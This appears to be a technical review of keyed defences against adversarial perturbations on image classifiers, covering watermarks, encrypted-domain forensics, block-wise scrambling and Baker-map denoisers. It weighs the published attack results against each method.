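A semi-fragile watermark is a hidden pattern that survives ordinary compression but breaks under other changes. Sun and Yang (2021), in *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed one to detect adversarial perturbations. The camera, or another trusted device, uses a secret key to mark each picture before an attacker can reach it. A detector in front of the classifier then reads the mark with the same key. Nothing is encrypted, so an attacker can see the marked picture, but they don't know where the mark is.

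Sun and Yang first attacked 100,000 JPEG squares with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and found that most of the change was in the 16 coefficients that describe the coarsest patterns. For each square of the image's brightness channel, their key selects five of those 16. One serves as a reference, and the other four each carry one secret bit in the lowest digit of the rounded coefficient. The detector reads the bits back and rejects the image if more than 1% are wrong.

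The mark survives recompression if the later compression uses a smaller rounding step than the marking software did. Suppose the software has rounded a coefficient to a multiple of 16, say 48. A later compression with a step of 10 changes it to 50, and the detector recovers 48 by rounding 50 to the nearest multiple of 16. This works for any step smaller than 16 because the later compression changes the coefficient by at most half its step, too little to bring it closer to another multiple of 16. Sun and Yang chose the steps of JPEG quality 50 so that the mark would survive recompression at any higher quality.

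They tested the watermark on 1,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, against three kinds of attacker. The first knew the classifier but not the watermark. The second made perturbations that would survive JPEG compression. The third knew the whole method except the key, and reset the last three binary digits of all 16 coefficients to their original values to guarantee that the mark stayed intact. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. Each pair of numbers in the table is the share of attacked images that the detector caught, followed by the share that passed the detector and changed the classifier's answer.

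| Attack | Unaware of the watermark | JPEG-resistant | Restores the watermark's digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 99.7% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 1.5% |
| CW | 34.1% / 4.7% | 38.4% / 25.3% | 0% / 0% |

The attacker who restored the digits always got past the detector but almost never fooled the classifier, because restoring them removed most of the perturbation. The watermark did worst against JPEG-resistant CW attacks, a quarter of which succeeded. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.25% of wrong bits raised the detection rate for these attacks to 85.1% and cut their success rate to 5.8%.

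The stricter threshold tolerates less legitimate change, such as recompression. On average, 0.07% of the bits were wrong after one recompression, 0.82% after two and 2.1% after three, so the original threshold tolerates about two rounds and the stricter threshold only one. Marking the images also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.63 percentage points across three networks.

This is direct evidence that a keyed mark can detect adversarial perturbations, and Sun and Yang tried to defeat it themselves, which many designers of defences don't do. But their strongest attacker computed the perturbation first and repaired the digits afterwards. An attacker who considered only changes that preserve those digits from the start might do better. All the attacks also aimed at one particular wrong label, chosen at random. Changing the answer to any wrong label usually takes a smaller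 perturbation, which would disturb fewer bits. If the images won't be recompressed, an authentication tag is the better detector, because it would have caught every image in the table.

*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (Li, Zong and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarial perturbation as protection and treats its removal as tampering. The method aims to stop people from using AI services to fake pictures of a particular person. It adds adversarial noise to the person's photographs to spoil an image generator's output, along with a fragile hidden message. If a forger tries to remove the noise by resizing or compressing the picture, the message breaks and the service refuses the request.

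The tests used image generators rather than classifiers, but one measurement is relevant to both. The message and the noise must both fit in the same image, so a random mask assigns each DCT coefficient to one or the other. After the noise was added, only 0.05% of the message bits were wrong with the mask, compared with about 36% without it. A perturbation can therefore leave a hidden mark almost intact if its maker knows which coefficients to avoid. In another test, an attacker who knew both the mask and the size of the squares got past the check, and the share of successful protections fell to 33%. Attackers who knew only one of the two failed.

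This message is also designed to be more fragile than Sun and Yang's watermark. Compression, resizing, blur and random noise break it, which suits a service meant to refuse any edited photograph. A classifier using it on pictures from ordinary websites would reject many harmless ones.

### Looking for forgeries in shuffled images

Tags and watermarks require someone to prepare the image in advance. In *Image Forensics in the Encrypted Domain*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to detect forgeries from the encrypted image alone, with no preparation and no key. They had in mind a forger who encrypts a doctored picture to get it past an inspector. They studied copy-move forgeries, in which the forger copies one part of a picture and pastes it over another.

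In one experiment, researchers took 11,000 greyscale photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and made a forged version of each that contained a copied area. They shuffled both versions with the Arnold permutation, which moves the pixel in row h and column w to row h + w and column h + 2w, wrapping around at the edges. Two rounds make the picture unrecognizable to a person. They then trained a small neural network on 10,000 of the shuffled pairs to tell forged pictures from originals, and tested it on the other 1,000. Accuracy rose from 67% when the copied area was 0.25% of the picture to 86% when it was 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell when they used more rounds of shuffling.

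The network probably succeeds because the Arnold permutation is regular. After two rounds, any two pixels that were side by side in the original are 3 rows and 5 columns apart, except where the permutation wraps them around the image's edges. A network can learn to compare pixels at that distance and detect the edges of a pasted area. After three rounds, the distance grows to 8 rows and 13 columns, which may explain why accuracy fell and why a network that processed larger areas did better.

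An inspector could unshuffle the image and run an ordinary forgery detector on the result, instead of working on the shuffled image. The only secret is the number of rounds, and at this size the original picture reappears after 192, so the inspector could try every possibility in a moment.

Yu and colleagues warn that their network may not work with more complex encryption. Semantic security rules out any such detector for a properly used modern cipher. Yu and colleagues also tested only forgeries much cruder than adversarial perturbations. Their smallest pasted area covers about 164 pixels and can change each of them drastically. A PGD perturbation changes nearly every pixel by only a few intensity levels and leaves no edge to detect.

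## Classifiers trained on images scrambled with a secret key

With keyed scrambling, the network classifies the scrambled image directly, so no decryption step restores a perturbation first. Researchers reported increasingly good results with this method between 2018 and 2021. Later attacks invalidated many of those results, so the figures below show what the designers measured at the time.

### A secret order for all the pixels

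Taran and colleagues began with the simplest scheme, which rearranges all the pixels of an image in one secret order. They tested it on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Each image in both sets has 784 pixels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁹³⁰ ways, so an attacker can't find the secret order by trying every one.

They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each set with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong before and after the attack. The CW figures are for the version that measures a change by the sum of the squared pixel changes.

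| Images and attack | Ordinary classifier | Classifier with secret pixel order |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW | 1.0 → 100 | 3.0 → 8.6 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 1.0 → 92.1 | 1.4 → 18.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CW | 7.5 → 100 | 11.5 → 12.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 8.6 → 60.6 | 11.2 → 27.5 |

Taran and colleagues appear to have computed the perturbations on the ordinary classifier, which would make this a transfer attack on the scrambled one. CW is poorly suited to transfer because it stops at the smallest change that fools one particular network, and a different network will often still classify the image correctly. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, and it did more damage. The researchers didn't test the same perturbations on a second ordinary network, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from the secret order and how much from poor transfer.

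They expected that hiding the scrambled image would stop an attacker from training a substitute for the scrambling step, but *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) later described such an attack on a block-wise scheme. The attack approximates the secret shuffle with a single linear layer.

A more immediate problem was that the full shuffle lowered accuracy on harder pictures. AprilPyone and Kiya tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The classifier's clean accuracy was 65.16%, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet it was 9.99%, compared with 73.70%. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which find edges and textures by sliding small filters across the picture, and a full shuffle destroys those edges and textures.

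### An encryption method designed for privacy

*Learnable Image Encryption* (Tanaka, 2018) offers a way around this problem, though its aim was privacy. The owner of a surveillance camera may want an outside company to train a network on the camera's pictures without letting the company's staff see the people in them. Tanaka's method divides each picture into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and scrambles the contents of every block in the same way. The blocks stay in place, so the coarse layout of the picture remains.

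Within a block, the method splits each 8-bit colour value into its upper and lower four bits, reverses some of the resulting numbers and shuffles them. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of reversal in which a blue value of 57 becomes 255 − 57 = 198. It adds that the splitting step is hard to reconcile with Tanaka's published code.

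Tanaka also added layers at the front of the network. The first filter is one block wide and moves one block at a time, so it can learn to handle the scrambling. With these layers, a network reached 86.3% accuracy on encrypted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 88.4% on plain ones. Accuracy fell to 46.8% with a chaotic cipher whose output looked equally random to a person.

AprilPyone and colleagues then tested in 2019 whether this privacy method also gave some robustness. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. This is about 25 of 255 intensity levels, three times the usual budget. For some networks, they also used adversarial training, which includes correctly labeled perturbed images in the training set.

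| Training images | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7% | 100% |
| Encrypted with one key | 16.6% | 26.9% |
| Encrypted with one key, adversarial training | 83.0% | 4.0% |
| Encrypted with a new key for each batch | 50.6% | 79.2% |
| New key for each batch, adversarial training | 61.7% | 69.0% |

The meaning of the 26.9% figure depends on which network's gradients produced the noise, and AprilPyone and colleagues don't specify this. They write only that they generated noise with PGD, added it to the test images and then encrypted the result. They probably didn't run PGD through the encryption with the correct key, because an attack of that size should then have fooled the network almost every time. In later work on similar scrambling, AprilPyone and Kiya found that attacks with the correct key succeeded on 100% of images.

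The noise therefore probably came from the plain network, or from the encrypted network with the encryption step left out. In either case the attacker had the wrong gradient, so the 26.9% error came from a misdirected perturbation. AprilPyone and colleagues compared it with an error of about 53% for the best adversarially trained network of the time, but that network had faced an attacker with its exact gradients, which is a much harder test.

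Oddly, one network got 83% of clean images wrong but only 4% of attacked ones. AprilPyone and colleagues describe it as biased towards adversarial examples. A likely reason is that PGD noise depends on the correct label, which it is designed to make less probable, and the network learned to recognize the label from the noise. If so, the perturbation still had a pattern after encryption that was clear enough for a network trained on encrypted images to use, although noise of this size is much easier to recognize than noise of the usual 8/255.

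*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) advises using a different key for each image to protect block-wise encryption against an attacker who has pairs of plain and encrypted images. This doesn't work for a keyed classifier because, as the errors with changing keys show, the network learns only if the key stays the same.

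### Three ways to scramble a block

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, adapted block-wise scrambling specifically to resist adversarial perturbations. They kept only the shuffle from Tanaka's method, dropping its extra layers and bit-splitting. Their longer paper on block-wise transformation (preprint 2020, journal 2021) compares the shuffle with two other methods.

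All three divide the image into blocks of M by M pixels and treat every block identically. A colour block has n = 3M² values. The value at position k is p(k) before scrambling and p′(k) after.

**Pixel shuffling** rearranges the values in a secret order α, which the software generates from the key:

p′(k) = p(α(k))

Despite the name, it moves colour values separately, so the red of one pixel may become the blue of another.

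**Bit flipping** leaves every value in its place. The key generates a string r of n bits, half of them 1, which selects the values to invert:

p′(k) = p(k) if r(k) = 0, and 255 − p(k) if r(k) = 1

Subtracting from 255 is the same as flipping all eight bits, and it turns a colour value into its photographic negative.

**FFX encryption** selects half the values in the same way, but replaces them using a real encryption method:

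p′(k) = p(k) if r(k) = 0, and Enc(p(k), P) if r(k) = 1

FFX is a format-preserving cipher, so it turns a number into another number with the same count of digits. Here it encrypts colour values as three-digit numbers under a password P, so each result lies between 0 and 999. The software then divides every value in the image by the largest one to return them to a scale from 0 to 1. Because there are only 256 possible colour values, the software can encrypt each of them once and keep the results in a lookup table.

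A block of 2 by 2 pixels has 12 colour values. The table below shows how shuffling and flipping change one such block, with and without a perturbation that moves every value by 8 steps. The secret order is 7, 2, 12, 5, 1, 10, 9, 4, 11, 6, 3, 8, so the seventh value comes first. The flipping string is 100110010110.

| | Clean block | Perturbed block |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 64 30 122 66 33 118 60 28 121 63 31 | 128 56 38 130 58 25 126 68 20 113 71 23 |
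| Shuffled | 118 64 31 66 120 121 28 122 63 33 30 60 | 126 56 23 58 128 113 20 130 71 25 38 68 |
| Flipped | 135 64 30 133 189 33 118 195 28 134 192 31 | 127 56 38 125 197 25 126 187 20 142 184 23 |

There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to order 12 values, and 924 ways to choose six of them to flip. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the size that AprilPyone and Kiya recommend, have 48 values. There are about 10⁶¹ ways to order these and about 32 trillion ways to choose 24 of them to flip.

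### What scrambling does to the size of a perturbation

In every row of the table, each value in the perturbed block differs from its clean counterpart by exactly 8. Shuffling moves a change to another position without altering it. Flipping can reverse its sign but not its size, because |(255 − a) − (255 − b)| = |a − b|. If t is the scrambling step, x the image and δ the perturbation, then for both methods:

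‖t(x + δ) − t(x)‖ = ‖δ‖

The changes that the budget allows in the scrambled image therefore correspond one-to-one with those it allows in the original. An attacker who has the key faces the same problem as one attacking an ordinary network, with the same ε. Shuffling and flipping hide which direction to push each colour value from an attacker without the key, but they don't weaken the perturbation or make it easier to detect by its size.

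FFX encryption, by contrast, gives neighbouring colour values unrelated entries in its lookup table. If the table turns 118 into 407 and 119 into 862, a change of one step, or 0.4% of the scale, becomes a change of 455 out of 999, or 46%. On average, two different three-digit numbers are about 334 apart, or a third of the scale, so FFX typically enlarges a one-step change around 85 times.

This applies only to the encrypted half of the values. In AprilPyone and Kiya's description of the algorithm, the final division also compresses the unencrypted half into roughly the bottom quarter of the scale, so a change of 8/255 there shrinks to about 2/255. FFX therefore enlarges some parts of a perturbation and reduces others.

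As with the avalanche effect, enlarging small changes doesn't help a defender who has no clean copy for comparison, because camera noise also changes colour values by a step or two and the lookup table scatters those values just as widely. The network still reached 92.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with FFX images, although this scattering should make them very hard to classify. It may have learned to rely mainly on the half of each block that FFX leaves unchanged.

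The enlargement helps an attacker who knows the table. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can usually choose any of 17 neighbouring colour values, whose table entries are scattered between 0 and 999. A change too small to notice in the picture can therefore move the network's input almost anywhere.

### The published results

AprilPyone and Kiya trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and four block sizes. They attacked the networks using PGD with ε = 8/255 and 50 steps, giving the attacker the network's weights and the algorithm but the wrong key. Each pair of numbers below gives the clean accuracy, then the attack's success rate. They measured success on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

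| Block size | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.45% / 9.80% | 95.32% / 9.62% | 93.67% / 1.77% |
| 4 × 4 | 91.84% / 3.30% | 93.41% / 4.64% | 92.30% / 1.96% |
| 8 × 8 | 85.12% / 4.00% | 91.54% / 84.34% | 91.99% / 1.41% |
| 16 × 16 | 76.22% / 3.42% | 92.68% / 98.98% | 91.38% / 1.60% |

The ordinary network classified 95.45% of clean images correctly, but PGD attacks on it succeeded every time. The main result was for FFX with 4 by 4 blocks, which classified 92.30% of the test images correctly when they were clean and 91.48% when they were attacked.

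On ImageNet, with the same block size and the larger ResNet50 network, FFX had an accuracy of 72.18% on clean images and 71.43% under PGD. The ordinary network's accuracy on clean images was 73.70%. Shuffling and flipping had clean accuracies of 72.41% and 72.63%, and PGD succeeded against them 5.69% and 6.56% of the time, respectively.

No earlier defence had come close to these figures. A fast form of adversarial training scored 83.80% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.44% under the same attack. The full pixel shuffle of Taran and colleagues scored 65.16% and 62.63% respectively. But the comparison with adversarial training is uneven, because that method has no key to withhold and the attacker had its true gradients, while the attacker on the keyed networks had misleading ones.

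Bit flipping failed almost completely with large blocks, even though the attacker still had the wrong key. AprilPyone and Kiya don't explain why, but the reason may be that a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. With 2 by 2 blocks, the pattern of flipped values repeats every two pixels, and the filters can adapt to it. With 16 by 16 blocks, each filter has to work with many different local patterns. The network would then respond in much the same way under any key, so an attacker could use any key, and the far larger number of possible keys for large blocks would not help.

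Their shorter 2020 paper also tested 4 by 4 pixel shuffling at ε = 32/255, a budget large enough for the noise to be plainly visible. Accuracy fell from 91.55% to 84.72% with 20 steps of PGD from the original image, and to 66.45% when PGD started from random noise within the budget. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from the amount of noise rather than its direction, as one would expect if the gradients were wrong.

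### Whose key the attacker uses

The longer paper also reports tests of query attacks, including SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and NATTACK, which searches for a distribution of perturbations that are likely to work. Against 4 by 4 pixel shuffling, SPSA succeeded 3.0% of the time and NATTACK 0.2%.

In these tests, though, the attacker's images were scrambled with the attacker's own, wrong key, as their threat model assumes. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (November 2020), AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker query the system with the correct key in place. The attacker didn't know the key but could send in any image and see the class probabilities.

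| Success rate on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, 4 × 4 blocks | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Full pixel shuffle | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
| No defence | 100% | 99.64% | 99.19% |

Square is a query attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. The paper describes both keyed defences as completely defeated, so the secret order gave practically no protection against someone who can query the finished system. In response, the paper proposes a group of networks with different keys that vote on the answer.

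In the 2021 journal version, AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge that query attacks are possible when the provider stores the key, and say that their query tests cover only systems where each user supplies it. Anyone who owned a self-driving car with a stored key could therefore run query attacks on it. Where users supply the key, every user must have it, so a single dishonest user could run PGD with it.

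### The designers' own adaptive tests

AprilPyone and Kiya also designed several adaptive attacks against their own methods, all using CIFAR-10 and 4 by 4 blocks. The numbers are success rates.

| Attack | Shuffling | Flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key, checked on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random key, checked on a batch of images | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Key improved step by step | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
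| Noise added to the scrambled image, then unscrambled | 3.87% | 78.22% | not reported |
| Gradients combined over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| PGD on a substitute network | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

In the single-image test, the attacker tried up to 20,000 random keys and stopped at the first one under which the network classified the image correctly. This is a weak test of a key because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a wrong key should pass by luck about one time in ten. The search would usually end long before it found a useful key.

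The step-by-step search is more serious. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries and keeps the swap if accuracy on a batch of 128 images improves. The attacker tries all 1,128 pairs of the 48 positions ten times. This broke bit flipping, despite its 32 trillion possible keys, because the attacker could improve the guess a little at a time. AprilPyone and Kiya answer that the attack requires the network's weights, but they assume in their own threat model that the attacker has them.

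The search's failure against shuffling is limited evidence of security. One swap puts at most two of the 48 values in their correct places, and that improvement may be too small to change the accuracy on 128 images. An attacker with the weights could instead use the loss, which also reflects small changes in the network's confidence.

The result for FFX has another weakness. AprilPyone and Kiya write that the password doesn't matter, so the attacker can assume any password. That is doubtful, since a different password should give a different lookup table. If they searched with the wrong password, the network would have received the wrong inputs even when they guessed exactly which values to encrypt.

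For the next attack, they scrambled the image with the key from the step-by-step search, ran PGD on the scrambled version and unscrambled the result. They describe the success rate as very low for both shuffling and flipping, but they report a rate of 78.22% for flipping. In the shorter 2020 paper, AprilPyone and Kiya had tried the same approach on shuffling with entirely random keys, which lowered accuracy only from 91.55% to 89.66%.

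Combining gradients over many keys is a standard attack on defences that transform each image in a new random way, because the attacker needs a perturbation that works on average. This defence always uses the same key, and thirty wrong keys reveal little about it, so the low success rates are unsurprising.

In the last test, the attacker trained a substitute network with their own key and transferred perturbations from it. FFX did worst, at 6.41%, which is still a low rate. AprilPyone and Kiya reported only one such transfer test for each method.

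In the journal version, AprilPyone and Kiya accept that the scrambling works by obfuscating gradients, the property that made earlier defences fail. They argue that theirs is harder to get around because the attacker must first guess the key. When the attacker had the correct key, every attack they tried succeeded on 100% of images, so the networks themselves had gained no robustness.

### Perturbations that became visible

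AprilPyone and Kiya report no number for FFX under the attack that adds noise to the scrambled image because they found no valid adversarial examples to count. After they reversed the encryption with the estimated key, the perturbations were plainly visible. Their sample picture for FFX is severely distorted, while the corresponding pictures for shuffling and flipping look much closer to the originals. This is the most direct published evidence that encryption can expose a perturbation, although AprilPyone and Kiya present it as a failed attack, not as a detection method.

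The lookup table explains the distortion. Suppose PGD moves an encrypted value from 407 to 415. The attacker has to decrypt 415 to turn the result back into a picture, but 415 has no connection with the colour value behind 407, and about three quarters of the three-digit codes don't correspond to any colour value. Half the values in the picture are therefore liable to become more or less random. The other half are distorted too, because undoing the division multiplies their changes by nearly four, so a maximum change of 8 steps becomes about 31.

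The finding applies only to an attacker who computes the perturbation on the encrypted image and then decrypts it. An attacker who perturbs the original picture can keep every change within 8 steps, so the picture looks normal regardless of how the lookup table later changes it. That limit allows 17 neighbouring colour values at each position, which gives an attacker who knows the table many possible perturbations to choose from. Shuffling and flipping don't produce the effect even when the attacker perturbs the encrypted image, because they preserve the size of a change during both encryption and decryption.

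AprilPyone and Kiya didn't build a detector either. They judged the distortion by eye and didn't measure how often a program would flag distorted pictures or mistakenly flag clean ones. Later detectors that use pixel shuffling look for disagreement between networks instead of visible noise.

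## Removing perturbations between encryption and decryption

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, found that a full pixel shuffle raised their classifier's error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 47%. Hu and colleagues avoid most of this loss by restoring the original order before classification, so that the classifier receives:

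x̂ = φ⁻¹(g(φ(x)))

The defence applies a secret rearrangement to the image, denoises the result and then reverses the rearrangement. With this defence, ResNet18 classified 92.43% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.28% without it.

Only the denoiser can remove the perturbation δ. If it left the image unchanged, φ⁻¹ would undo φ, as decryption undoes encryption in transport, and the classifier would receive x + δ.

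### Why the denoiser needed a secret

The denoiser follows a design from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). A faint perturbation grows as it passes through a classifier's layers, so a denoiser that removes most of the noise may still leave enough to change the predicted class. The design therefore trains the denoiser to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the unperturbed one. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), this method won the defence contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, where it held up well against transfer attacks.

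The denoiser failed against attackers who had its weights. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD through both. With perturbations limited to only 4/255, they cut accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Hu and colleagues add the secret rearrangement to stop an attacker from computing the gradient through both networks.

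### The Baker map

The rearrangement is the Baker map, which takes its name from kneading dough: it stretches pieces of the image and stacks them. Fridrich turned it into an image cipher in *Symmetric ciphers based on two-dimensional chaotic maps* (1998). The key is a list of strip widths that add up to the width of the image. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a 4 × 4 image whose pixels are numbered from 0 to 15:

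| Original | Key (1, 1, 2) | Key (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 3 | 6 2 7 3 | 15 11 7 3 |
| 4 5 6 7 | 14 10 15 11 | 5 1 6 2 |
| 8 9 10 11 | 13 9 5 1 | 13 9 14 10 |
| 12 13 14 15 | 12 8 4 0 | 12 8 4 0 |

With the key (1, 1, 2), the procedure is:

1. Cut the image into vertical strips that are one, one and two pixels wide.
2. Cut each strip into boxes of four pixels. Each narrow strip is a single box, and the wide strip makes two boxes of 2 × 2.
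3. Turn each box into a row by reading its columns from left to right, each from the bottom up. The first strip becomes 12, 8, 4, 0, and the lower 2 × 2 box becomes 14, 10, 15, 11.
4. Stack the rows from the bottom of the new image upwards, starting with the leftmost strip.

For an image of N by N pixels, let nᵢ be the width of strip i, which must divide N exactly, and let Nᵢ₋₁ be the total width of the strips to its left. A pixel in column w and row h moves to column w′ and row h′:

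w′ = (N/nᵢ)(w − Nᵢ₋₁) + (h mod N/nᵢ)

h′ = (nᵢ/N)(h − (h mod N/nᵢ)) + Nᵢ₋₁

Columns and rows start at 0, and rows count from the bottom. Pixel 7 starts in column 3 of row 2, so under the first key it moves to column 2 of row 3, the top row. (The paper prints Nᵢ in place of Nᵢ₋₁, but only the version above reproduces its own example.)

*Secure image ciphering based on chaos* outlines Fridrich's full cipher, which also changes the grey levels and repeats the procedure until the picture looks like television static. Hu and colleagues only move pixels, and do so once or twice, because their denoiser, a convolutional network, needs some local structure. In their tests, accuracy generally fell with more repetitions.

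A 32 × 32 image has 4.7 × 10⁷ possible keys. Hu and colleagues point out that an attacker is very unlikely to pick the defender's key by chance, but a cipher also has to withstand an attacker who tries every key. *Cryptographic requirements for chaotic secure communications* sets the minimum at 2¹⁰⁰ keys, and a 32 × 32 image has only about 2²⁵·⁵. The number of keys grows with image size, and a 128 × 128 image has about 10³¹, which would meet the minimum.

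### Training the denoiser

Hu and colleagues first train the classifier on clean images and freeze its weights. They then perturb the training images with FGSM or seven steps of PGD, using the gradient of the classifier alone, and scramble the results with the secret key. The denoiser, a type of convolutional network called a U-net, learns to reduce the difference between the cleaned, unscrambled picture and the original. It also learns to reduce the difference between the classifier's responses to those two pictures, measured after the classifier's last block of convolutional layers.

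A separate step unscrambles the pixels, so the denoiser never learns to do it. Hu and colleagues give a security reason for this. If the denoiser also unscrambled the pixels, someone with its weights could feed it a simple pattern, such as a single bright column, and work out the key from where the bright pixels came out.

Scrambling doesn't make the noise easier to remove. Like any pixel shuffle, the Baker map preserves the size of each change, so the denoiser has to remove the same amount of noise from a picture with less recognizable structure. Any benefit has to come from what the attacker doesn't know. The size of the denoiser's correction might also help flag suspicious images, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it as a detector.

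### Results without the weights or the key

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the design and had the training data, but had neither the key nor the trained weights. The attacker therefore trained a copy of the system from a different random starting point and attacked that. Hu and colleagues computed perturbations from four gradients:

1. the gradient of the classifier alone;
2. the gradient of the classifier and a denoiser trained on unscrambled images;
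3. the gradient of the whole system, trained and run with the attacker's own key;
4. the gradient of the whole system, with a new random key at each step of PGD.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For the two denoisers, each accuracy under attack is the lowest obtained with any of the four gradients.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
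| None | 95.28% | 47.15% | 10.01% | 7.11% |
| Adversarial training | 84.74% | 72.17% | 71.26% | 70.16% |
| Denoiser, no scrambling | 93.58% | 81.15% | 64.78% | 62.37% |
| Denoiser with scrambling | 92.43% | 78.96% | 83.32% | 77.87% |

The two bottom rows isolate the effect of the key. Scrambling raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD by 15.5 percentage points and slightly lowered accuracy on clean images and under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, scrambling raised accuracy under the same PGD attack from 44.46% to 59.40% and slightly raised accuracy under FGSM.

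The denoiser provides more of the protection than the key does. Without any scrambling, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 7.11% to 62.37%, although part of that gain came from the attacker not having the denoiser's weights.

With scrambling, a single step of FGSM did more damage than seven steps of PGD. PGD normally does more damage when an attacker has good gradients, as the unscrambled denoiser's results show. The reversal suggests that the key works by sending PGD in the wrong direction, while FGSM still does harm through the amount of noise it adds. Longer PGD attacks might do more damage, since accuracy fell by more than five points between 7 and 20 steps and Hu and colleagues didn't test beyond that.

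Their evaluation is also lenient because they chose the one gradient of the four that did the most damage across the whole test set, while a real attacker could try all four on each image. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* is stricter and counts an image as safe only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. The scrambled denoiser would probably score lower by that measure.

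Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the right key but not the weights, and accuracy was much lower than when the attacker had a wrong key. Key length made little difference. The key (16, 16), the only possible key with two numbers, protected about as well as a key with twelve, as long as the attacker used a different key.

### Results with public weights

Hu and colleagues say everything in their defence except the key may be public, but the figures above also depend on the weights being secret. They tested public weights separately and report those results mainly as graphs.

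When the weights of both the classifier and the denoiser were public, one pass of the Baker map wasn't enough. An attacker without the right key could still seriously reduce accuracy by running PGD through the real networks with a new random key at every step. Hu and colleagues found that a second pass stopped this attack but slightly lowered accuracy on clean and FGSM images. They suggest that two passes make the scrambled images random enough that an attacker can't easily produce similar ones.

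The geometry of the map supports this explanation. On a 32 × 32 image, the strips can be only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, and the map rearranges pixels in the same local pattern in every strip of a given width, wherever the strip lies. One pass with any of the 47 million keys therefore uses only patterns from the same set of five. The defender's key in the main experiment, (2, 16, 8, 4, 1, 1), used all five. A convolutional denoiser applies the same filters across the whole image, so it had probably learned to handle most of what any other key would produce, and a wrong key gave nearly the right gradient. The final unscrambling also helps the attacker, because it returns the gradient to the correct pixels whichever key the attacker uses.

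With two passes, the defence did much better than adversarial training on every test except FGSM on CIFAR-100, where it was slightly worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since only their defence uses a secret key. When they kept the denoiser's weights secret and published only the classifier's, the random-key attack stopped working and one pass was enough. But the owner then has to hide a large network as well as a key, and Hu and colleagues had argued for using a key partly because it is easier to keep secret than a network's weights.

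### Secret sign changes in a frequency transform

Hu and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 defence of Taran and colleagues, which they considered the best existing defence with a key. Taran's defence applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses on small squares, to the whole image and divides the resulting coefficients into four groups. It leaves the group for the coarsest patterns unchanged and uses a secret key to flip the signs of some coefficients in one of the other three. The reverse transform then turns the coefficients back into an image, which a network classifies. The full system has between 3 and 15 such networks, each with its own key, and adds up their outputs.

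This causes far less distortion than shuffling pixels. With 15 networks, the system's error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 19.2%, slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's 21%. Under the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the system's error was 20.92%, while the same attack fooled the ordinary classifier every time.

The defence did much worse in tests by Hu and colleagues. Under 20 steps of PGD, it classified 50.05% of images correctly with three networks and only 39.05% with 15. Taran and colleagues had used only Carlini–Wagner attacks, which transfer poorly.

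One of their experiments suggests that the key contributed little even there. They replaced the sign changes with zeros in three fixed groups of coefficients, which involves no secret. The error under the same attack was 23.28%, compared with 22.42% for three networks with secret sign changes.

Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness to how little the sign changes alter a picture. *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019), a follow-up to the 2019 paper, calls the effect "perceptually almost unnoticeable". Networks trained on such similar pictures learn much the same thing whatever the key, so perturbations transfer between them. This could also explain why adding networks weakened the defence, since averaging over many keys leaves mostly what the networks have in common.

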